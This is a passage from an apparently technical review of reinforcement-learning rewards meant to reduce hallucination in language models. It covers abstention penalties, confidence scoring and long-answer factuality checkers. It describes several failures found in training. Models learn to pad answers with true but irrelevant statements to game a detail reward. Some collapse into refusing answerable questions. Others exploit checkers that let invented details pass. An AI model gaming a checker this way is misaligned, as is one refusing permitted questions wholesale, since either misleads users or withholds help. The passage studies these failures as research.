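Kalai and colleagues then examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade in this all-or-nothing way and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test academic knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

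Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four right. An accuracy leaderboard ranks the guessing model higher, by 64 to 60, even though it makes 36 errors and the abstaining model makes none. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guessing.

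The first half of their paper explains why there are questions models can only guess at. They prove that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. This bound holds for well-calibrated base models. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable after post-training, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

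They propose writing the threshold into the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for $L$ with $a = 0$. At $t = 0.9$ it is 9, the same as in the stricter SimpleQA score. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the threshold isn't stated, the penalty can determine whether a model that answers rarely or often scores best. Stating it lets a single model score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, which graders can check by comparing the model's accuracy and errors across thresholds.

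The argument about incentives is hard to fault, but it is less secure as an explanation of why today's models hallucinate. The theorem concerns an ideal test-taker, and developers don't have to train on the scores that leaderboards report. Kalai and colleagues support the link between grading and hallucination with a survey of grading rules, not with an experiment showing that changing the grading reduces hallucinations. Experiments do support the narrower claim that refusals vanish when accuracy itself is the training reward. But Becker and colleagues got models to guess about obscure people through SFT alone, with no score involved.

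A model may also be unable to apply a threshold stated in the prompt. To abstain correctly below 75%, it has to estimate that its chance of answering a particular question correctly is, for example, 60%, and a penalty doesn't provide that estimate. Ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a model could learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions penalties.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which differs between users and applications, so any standard value is somewhat arbitrary. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves out the size of an error and the many ways to express doubt. Answering the birthday question with "sometime in autumn" is more honest than inventing a date and more useful than refusing to answer, but a grader that requires a date may reject it.

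### One point off for a wrong answer

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest penalty as a training reward. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-1$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 50%. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks, two of which have questions that require several facts.

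They compared ordinary SFT on the reference answers, R-Tuning, and RL with a binary reward that scored abstentions the same as errors. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference with "I don't know" if none was correct. The table gives averages over the four test sets for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, first from memory and then with retrieved documents in the prompt.

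| Training | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained | Documents: correct | Documents: wrong | Documents: abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
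| RL, TruthRL reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model answered from memory, SFT led to fewer correct answers and many more wrong ones. The binary reward gave the most correct answers but left the model unable to abstain. Compared with the binary reward, the TruthRL reward lowered accuracy from memory by 5.7 points and errors by 42.8 points. If the TruthRL model would otherwise have answered like the binary-reward model, only about 12% of its abstentions from memory replaced a correct answer, and 21% did with documents. On that assumption, it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

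Wei and colleagues say that TruthRL also raises accuracy, but compared with no training, it did so only for the Llama model with documents. Without documents, Llama's accuracy fell by one point. Accuracy also fell for Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model they trained, from 22.7% to 18.6% without documents and from 38.6% to 37.6% with them. Most of the improvement from TruthRL comes from the models abstaining on questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly.

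The comparison with R-Tuning is the most useful for a developer choosing between teaching refusals by example and by reward. From memory, the two methods produced about as many refusals, but the RL model gave 11 points more correct answers and 13 points fewer wrong ones. The difference was far larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that neither method trained on. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. The RL model refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. Training on examples seems to have taught the model a general habit of refusing, which training with the reward avoided. R-Tuning's labels depend on the training questions, so a different selection of questions might have done less damage.

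Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty at 1. They don't express the three settings as thresholds, but the formula gives 25%, 50% and 75%. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $-0.5$ | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
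| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% added 9.7 points of abstentions and removed 6.1 points of correct answers, so about 63% of the answers it gave up were right, which is within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. When the threshold rose from 25% to 50%, only 13% of the answers it gave up were right, which is lower than predicted. These are net differences between separate training runs, so the agreement is only rough.

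Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. However, they measure truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same formula as the reward they recommend. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward can be set to suit the application, which is more useful than a single best value.

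### Following what the model knows

A fixed penalty applies equally to every question. Wei and colleagues tried to improve on this by giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 samples before training. This improved results with the binary reward but slightly lowered the average score with the TruthRL reward, from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the labels marking these questions went out of date as the model improved.

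*KARL* updates the estimate during training, using the rollouts that GRPO already samples. A question counts as answerable if at least one rollout in its group is correct. Correct answers always score $+1$ and wrong answers $-1$, while abstentions score $-1$ if the question is answerable and $+1$ if it is not.

A short calculation shows how permissive this is. Consider a group with $k$ answers, each with a chance $p$ of being right, and at least one abstention. If any of the answers is right, the abstentions score $-1$ and the answers score more on average. If none is right, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$, the abstentions score 2 points more. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the balance favours answering when

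$$p > (1-p)^k.$$

The threshold is 50%, as in TruthRL, when the group contains one answer. It falls to about 28% with four answers and about 20% with seven. The reward therefore permits much riskier answers, mainly on questions the model usually tries to answer.

There are two training stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a plain reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions give no signal in the second half of the data, so they can't push the model into refusing before it has learned to recall more. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward. The researchers trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, without documents, and ran TruthRL's reward on the same data for comparison. These are the results on held-out Natural Questions:

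| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| RL, correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| RL, TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

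KARL produces more correct answers and more wrong ones than TruthRL's reward. Some of this difference is probably due to the lower threshold rather than a better estimate of what the model knows. Which method scores higher depends on the penalty for an error. With a one-point penalty, KARL scores higher on the Llama model (26.0 to 23.4) but lower on the Qwen model (2.1 to 6.8). With a three-point penalty, it scores lower on both.

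KARL did better than TruthRL's reward outside its training data. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the Llama model trained with KARL answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 9.5% wrongly, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% with TruthRL's reward. Correct answers rose by 18.7 percentage points and errors by 5.5, which is a net gain even if an error counts three times as much as a correct answer. On BBH, a reasoning test, TruthRL's reward cut the Llama model's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL cut it only to 62.5%.

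The paper combines the three rates into one reliability score and claims that KARL scores highest on every dataset with both models. But in its own results on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the Qwen model scored 91.1 with TruthRL's reward and 89.4 with KARL.

The balance between the two stages matters a lot. When the first stage used only the plain reward, the Llama model stopped abstaining and never started again, because no rollout contained an abstention for the second stage to reinforce. When the first stage used only the adaptive reward, accuracy fell to 36.0%, below the untrained model's. Stopping after the first stage gave 50.6% correct answers and 31.4% wrong answers, which some users might prefer.

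TruthRL's reward was unstable in these experiments. With batches of 64 questions, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Even when training didn't collapse, the reward alone didn't determine how often the model abstained. With the same reward, the Llama model answering Natural Questions from memory abstained on 25% of questions in Wei and colleagues' run and 54% in the run for KARL. Wei and colleagues had trained on CRAG instead of Natural Questions, and other settings may have differed too.

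### When training ends in blanket refusal

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov try to predict such collapses from a number that a developer can measure before RL. They consider tasks with two kinds of response. One earns a payoff $b$ without any check. The other is an attempt, which earns $r$ if a checker accepts it and nothing otherwise. If the model's attempts succeed with probability $p$, an attempt earns $pr$ on average, so training should favour attempts when

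$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

In their code task, the model says whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns $b$, because passing tests can't prove that a function has no bugs. The answer "buggy" earns $r$ only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. A collapsed model answers "correct" for every function.

In their abstention task, the unchecked response is "I don't know", so a collapsed model gives that response to every question. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong answer. Adding $L$ to all three makes the unchecked payoff $L$ and the payoff for a correct attempt $1 + L$. The condition $p(1+L)/L > 1$ then simplifies to the familiar $p > L/(1+L)$.

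They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K. It began with 70.1% accuracy when it answered and abstained on 2% of problems, so the critical penalty was $0.701/0.299 \approx 2.34$. These are the results after 100 steps:

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

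The model answered either nearly everything or nearly nothing, which counts against the idea that a penalty teaches a model to decide question by question whether to answer. Under the highest penalty, it refused even problems it could reliably solve. Under the lower ones, it still answered most of the problems on which abstaining had a higher expected reward. It was somewhat selective at a penalty of 2.93, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training and on 1% of the others. The highest penalty is close to the value of 9 that Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests with a 90% threshold, so a penalty that is reasonable for grading a finished model can evidently make a weak one abstain on nearly everything when used as a training reward.

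The run at 2.93 also broke the simple rule, since its 70.1% accuracy was below the required 75%. It recovered because its accuracy when answering passed 75% within 40 steps, which made answering worthwhile again. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Below the threshold, each update makes attempts rarer, but the checker also improves the remaining ones. If $p$ rises fast enough, the model recovers. If the model stops attempting answers first, it has nothing left to learn from. Under the penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached 80% and 77% in the two runs, short of the required 90%.

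To test this explanation, they built a control called a lottery. It rewards attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so the average reward starts out the same but better attempts get no extra reward. They ran it on problems in Datalog, a simple logic language, where the model must say whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine runs with a real checker did not. They didn't run the lottery on the abstention task, so the race is only a plausible explanation there. The race might also explain why the model in Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) abstained too much for a while under one penalty and permanently under a harsher one.

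The threshold also moves because of questions on which the unchecked response is right. In the code task, half of the programs really are correct. Training on them reinforces the verdict "correct", and since the model uses the same weights throughout, this carries over to the buggy programs. The condition for a training step to make the model more honest becomes

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa,$$

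where $\kappa$ measures this extra pull and $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate with most weight on items where the model still gives both verdicts. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, $\kappa$ shrinks. One code model, trained with $pr/b = 1.25$, flagged 66% of buggy programs before RL, none after 30 steps and 39% after 100. A developer who stopped this run early would have thought it lost.

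A larger payoff for attempts prevents collapse, but above a certain ratio the model starts to report bugs in correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov used the models' gradients to predict a ceiling of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about the same as before RL. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%.

Their abstention task has no such ceiling, because every GSM8K problem has an answer. A realistic training set would also contain questions nobody can answer, for which "I don't know" is right. By the same logic, training on those questions should make the model more likely to refuse answerable ones, and a high reward for answers should make it invent answers to unanswerable ones. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, models lost accuracy on solvable problems when half of their training problems were unanswerable. This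 fits the first prediction, but it could have other explanations.

Bottman and Oblomkov also propose a schedule, "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with a ratio safely above 1, so that the success rate rises, and lowers the payoff once the model has improved enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower payoff. On harder Datalog problems, training at a ratio of 0.92 from the start reduced the rate of honest answers on underivable conclusions to between 4% and 15%, and the rate recovered only to between 20% and 47%. When a first phase rewarded only valid proofs, and so raised the success rate, training with the same payoff afterwards left the model answering honestly on 78% to 82% of underivable conclusions in three runs.

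For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. Under the mildest penalty, the GSM8K model's accuracy rose to 79%, which by the formula would allow a penalty of about 3.8 instead of 2.34. However, they tested the schedule only on Datalog, and KARL's experiments suggest that a first phase with no reward for abstaining can eliminate abstentions, leaving none for a later penalty to reinforce. The first phase therefore has to favour answering while preserving some abstentions.

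These results all come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps. Datalog is an artificial task, the bugs in the code task are single deliberate changes, and many of the measured thresholds are based on one run at each end. The comparison of $pr$ with $b$ is simple enough that it probably holds more widely, but the exact thresholds and ceilings probably don't. This is especially likely because the experiments left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov show would move the threshold.

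### Stating a probability

With an abstention reward, the developer has to choose one confidence threshold for everyone, below which the model should decline to answer. A doctor and someone writing a pub quiz would choose different thresholds. If the model gave its answer with a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, each user could apply their own threshold.

Let $c$ be the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error $(c-y)^2$ is known as the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add it as a penalty to the usual reward for correctness:

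$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and subtracting this from the average correctness $p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $c = p$ and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so answers that are more likely to be right still score higher. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.27 if it states 90%.

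Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. If the reward were only for correctness, the stated confidence would not affect the score, so training would not reward the model for making it accurate.

The formula looks very different from a penalty for wrong answers, but it is closely related. Take the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues at threshold $t$ and multiply it by $1-t$. A correct answer then scores $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, or $y - t$ in both cases. A model with confidence $c$ answers at every threshold below $c$ and abstains, for a score of 0, at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

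$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = cy - \frac{c^2}{2}.$$

Twice this is $2cy - c^2$, which equals $y - (c-y)^2$ because $y^2 = y$. Rewarding stated confidence this way is therefore the same as testing the model's decisions to answer or abstain at every threshold at once. A developer who cares mostly about high thresholds could give them more weight in the average and get a different reward that still favours honesty.

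The derivation assumes that the model can tell what its chance is. If it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, the best it can do is to state its average accuracy every time. A model that is right on 60 out of 100 questions and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. It scores 0.36. If the same model could say "100%" for the 60 correct answers and "0%" for the rest, it would score 0.6. In general, a calibrated model's average reward is

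$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = (\mathbb{E}[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

so the reward favours telling questions apart as well as answering more of them correctly. A low calibration error doesn't show that a model has learned to tell them apart. An evaluation also needs to report how much the stated confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

Some of the necessary information seems to be in the model already before RL. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the probabilities the model assigned to its answers matched its accuracy well after pre-training but less well after RL. However, these are token probabilities, and a model still has to learn to put them into words. Wei and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was often wrong even when its output confidence was high. Training with the TruthRL reward raised this confidence further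 and made confident errors rarer, but the trained model gives users only an answer or a refusal, without stating its confidence.

A reward for stated confidence may also be worse than a plain correctness reward at teaching a model to recall facts it barely knows. Under the plain reward, raising the chance of a right answer by 10 points adds 0.1 to the expected reward, whatever the starting chance. Under the combined reward, going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, but going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A rare correct answer with a stated confidence of 5% receives less than 0.1, compared with 1 under the plain reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would offset part of this difference. KARL's approach of practising recall first and adding the incentive for honesty later might also help, as long as the model still states a range of confidences when the later reward is added, so that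 training can reinforce the better ones.

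## Rewards for factual accuracy in long answers

A single stated probability suits a two-word answer, but a biography can contain dozens of claims, and the model may be more likely to get some right than others. To use RL on such answers, a developer needs a program that scores a whole answer. Most methods automate the check behind FActScore by splitting the answer into claims, looking up evidence, judging each claim and combining the judgements. A model can raise this score by getting more facts right, but also by writing less or changing the subject.

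### From an answer to a number

In an example from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B describes Bellevue Hospital in New York and lists Willard Van Orman Quine as a philosopher and logician who worked there as a psychiatrist. A checker might split this into three claims: Quine was a philosopher, he was a logician, and he worked at Bellevue as a psychiatrist. The checker then searches for pages about Quine, and a judging model marks the first two claims as supported and the third as unsupported, which gives a precision of two thirds.

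How an answer is split into claims affects its score. If the extractor had treated "philosopher and logician" as one claim, the precision would be one half. Each claim also has to make sense on its own, because nobody can check "he ran it until 1913" without knowing who "he" is and what "it" refers to. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, takes the surrounding sentences into account, and checks the claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia.

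The search step can fail to find evidence for a true claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared about 693,000 claims by a 14-billion-parameter model with Wikipedia. A judging model classified 79.6% of the claims as supported, 3.8% as refuted and 16.6% as undecidable from Wikipedia. The undecided claims outnumbered the refuted ones by more than four to one, so a reward depends heavily on how it treats them. VeriScore counts them as unsupported, which penalises true but obscure facts. A checker that looks only for contradictions lets them pass, so the model can invent details that few web pages are likely to contradict, such as Quine having been a psychiatrist at Bellevue.

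The judging model also makes mistakes. Li and colleagues trained one model to compare answers with a list of known facts, and it was right on 73 of 81 English test questions. Another model judged single claims without any documents and was right 83% of the time on a test in which half the claims were false. Even a judge with 90% accuracy would misjudge an average of two claims in a 20-claim answer.

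### The cost of checking every rollout

Early work avoided most of the checking by running the checker once on each answer, before training. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, ranked them by factuality and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. *FLAME* builds its factual preference pairs the same way. With this approach, the model learns from answers written by an old version of itself. Online RL uses new rollouts, which the checker has to score before every update.

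The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running the searches and judgements in parallel. This required eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 graphics processors, as many processors as they used to update the policy. When Li and colleagues trained with FActScore as the reward, generating rollouts took 35 seconds of a training step, checking them took 1,056 seconds and everything else took 50 seconds.

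In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) save time by simplifying the check. They collect up to ten web pages for each prompt before training and skip splitting the answer into claims. Their judging model checks the whole answer against the most relevant passages for contradictions, which is two to four times as fast as VeriScore. But they find the pages by searching for a reference answer, so if a rollout contains a different false claim, the stored pages may not contradict it.

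### Eighteen true claims and two false ones

Suppose one answer contains 18 true claims and two false ones, and another contains three claims, all true. Most readers would probably find the first more useful, but its precision is 0.9, while the shorter answer's is 1. A reward that gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other widens the gap from 0.1 to 1.

The precision reward and the all-or-nothing reward encourage short answers for different reasons. If a model has a 95% chance of being right about each claim, its expected precision is 0.95 whether it makes three claims or twenty. Precision therefore rewards a model for leaving out the claims it is least sure of, but not for brevity itself. The all-or-nothing reward penalises every additional claim, since the chance of making no error is 86% with three claims and only 36% with twenty. It also gives a refusal the full reward, because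 a refusal contains no errors.

Mistakes by the checker make this worse. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, it will reject about a third of fully correct answers with 20 claims but only 6% of those with three.

Developers can counter this by adding a reward for the number of true claims, although a model can increase this reward with true but irrelevant statements. They can also have a judging model compare the answer with one from the original model, which penalises irrelevance if the judge detects it. A third option is to use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to a model that already writes full answers.

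### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combine the first two remedies in one reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{I}[\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y_{\text{ref}}].$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims in the answer $y$ and $T$ is the total number of claims. The judge is the original model, which writes its own answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ and then chooses between $y$ and $y_{\text{ref}}$. An answer in the wrong format scores $-1$.

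The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also acts like an extra false claim, which lowers the scores of short answers most. The answer with 18 true and two false claims now scores $18/21 \approx 0.86$ and the one with three true claims scores 0.75, so the longer answer scores higher even without the other terms. A short answer with no false claims needs seven true ones to beat it, which gives a score of 0.875. If the judge prefers only the longer answer and $\mu = 0.1$, the longer answer's score rises to 0.96, which is again the higher of the two.

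The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000 synthetic questions, using SFT before RL. For SFT, they showed the model two examples of careful reasoning about facts, sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and trained it on the answer to each question with the highest precision. As in *FLAME*, the model learned from its own answers. GRPO could start without SFT, but they found that SFT made training more stable and improved the answers. They used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO or, as a baseline, for DPO on pairs of answers with similar lengths but different precision.

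The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
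| SFT, then GRPO: precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO: all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

SFT contributed almost half of the improvement in precision, but it removed a quarter of the supported claims. GRPO restored them and added more. In the version with precision and relevance, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer.

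The second GRPO row shows reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it should measure doesn't. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that it lacked details about his work, and then gave a long, accurate account of immigration law.

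The abstract of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also lists less detailed answers as a form of reward hacking. That didn't happen in these final experiments, where rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set the weight of the detail term to zero in the model they present as their main result, so its improvement comes from the precision and relevance terms.

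The paper concludes that online RL avoids the loss of quality that DPO causes, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone, while the main GRPO model's reward also included a relevance term. When the GRPO reward used precision alone, GRPO beat DPO by about two points in precision and six in win rate. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by another 11 points, so it seems to matter more here than the choice of algorithm.

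The win rate is the paper's only measure of general ability, and it covers only the same factual prompts. It can favour inaccurate answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, won 68% of comparisons with the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B on these prompts, although only 38% of its claims were supported, compared with 51% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The paper reports no tests of maths or coding and no human check of the claims. VeriScore provided both the reward and the final score, though it ran on different models for each, so some of the gain could come from learning to produce claims that VeriScore counts as supported.

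### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward they call binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer scores 0 if the judging model finds a contradiction with the retrieved passages and 1 otherwise. They ran GRPO on Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They did not add another SFT stage because Qwen's developers had already fully post-trained the models.

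They argue that a binary score is harder to game because it gives no partial credit. A continuous score may rise slightly when a model adds a safe but empty sentence, and RL can exploit these small gains. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the exact solution of the RL objective supports this argument. They set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the larger model. If precision were the reward, the probability of an answer with a precision of 0.91 would increase by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to one with 0.90. Under the binary reward, all answers without detected errors are weighted by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the original model. GRPO rescales rewards and never reaches the exact solution, but the difference between the two rewards should persist in a weaker form.

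The method worked best when it both checked the whole answer at once and gave a binary score. A binary version of VeriScore, which gave 1 to answers above 0.5, remained sensitive to style and lowered the quality of the answers. Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led the policy to write accurate but less relevant statements. When the same judging model rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy learned to imitate the styles that the judge rated highly.

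The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results. For biographies and WildHalu, it gives the share of unsupported claims. For PopQA and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it gives the share of wrong answers. AlpacaEval compares answers to general instructions, adjusting for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability, including reasoning, maths and coding.

| Training | Biographies | WildHalu | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ten tests |
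| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

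Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate, which is further evidence that a judge can score detail above truth. VeriScore and Binary RAR reduced errors in long answers by similar amounts, and were almost equal on WildHalu. They differed mainly on AlpacaEval, where the model trained with VeriScore lost more than a fifth of its score. The VeriScore baseline appears to have no relevance term, so this decline is consistent with what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when they rewarded precision alone.

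The all-or-nothing reward produced shorter answers, as the arithmetic predicts, but the model mostly removed unsupported claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5.

The abstract of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, but these are percentage-point drops, from 71.2% to 26.8% and from 50.0% to 28.3%. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The model made fewer errors because it abstained more, with abstention rising to 55.2% on PopQA and 27.5% on GPQA. The reported rates imply that correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. About 5% of the answers the model withheld on PopQA, and 17% on GPQA, would have been right. It hadn't forgotten the answers, since its accuracy was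 as high as before when the prompt told it to guess.

This is a surprisingly good result for a reward that gives an abstention as many points as a correct answer. In the threshold formula for abstention rewards, this reward has $a = 1$ and $L = 0$, so a model should answer only if it is 100% certain. GRPO weakens this incentive because a group in which every rollout is either correct or an abstention gives no signal, so questions the model reliably answers don't push it towards abstaining. The KL penalty also limits how far training can push the model towards abstaining.

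That restraint is fragile, because in one experiment with $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one, so the safe value seems to depend on the model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any general ability test fell by more than 10%, so stopping early may explain some of the preserved ability. It is unclear how the VeriScore baseline lost 23% on AlpacaEval under the same rule.

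### Rewarding what an answer covers

Li and colleagues' method, KLCF, also compares an answer with what it should have included, which neither of these rewards does. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims and keep those that Wikipedia supports. They then remove duplicates and minor facts, leaving a checklist of about 11 true claims that the model can produce.

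During RL, a judging model marks each fact on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is the share of all checklist facts that are consistent with the answer. The precision reward is the same share, counting only the facts the answer addresses. A third reward covers claims that aren't on the checklist. It comes from a truthfulness model, fine-tuned from the same base model on checked claims, which estimates whether each claim in the answer is true. The main version weights recall, precision and truthfulness at ¼, ¼ and ½. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

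Suppose the answer with 18 true and two false claims covers nine of the 11 facts, contradicts one and misses one, while the answer with three true claims covers three facts. If the truthfulness model were perfect, the longer answer would score

$$\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{9}{11} + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{9}{10} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{18}{20} \approx 0.88,$$

and the shorter one would score 0.82.

This reward needs no searches during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, checking takes 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 seconds with FActScore.

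Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The next table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model when training started from either the base model or an SFT model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. LongFact prompts call for several paragraphs about a given subject. The LongFact recall score is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 100%. The win rates compare each trained model with its starting point.

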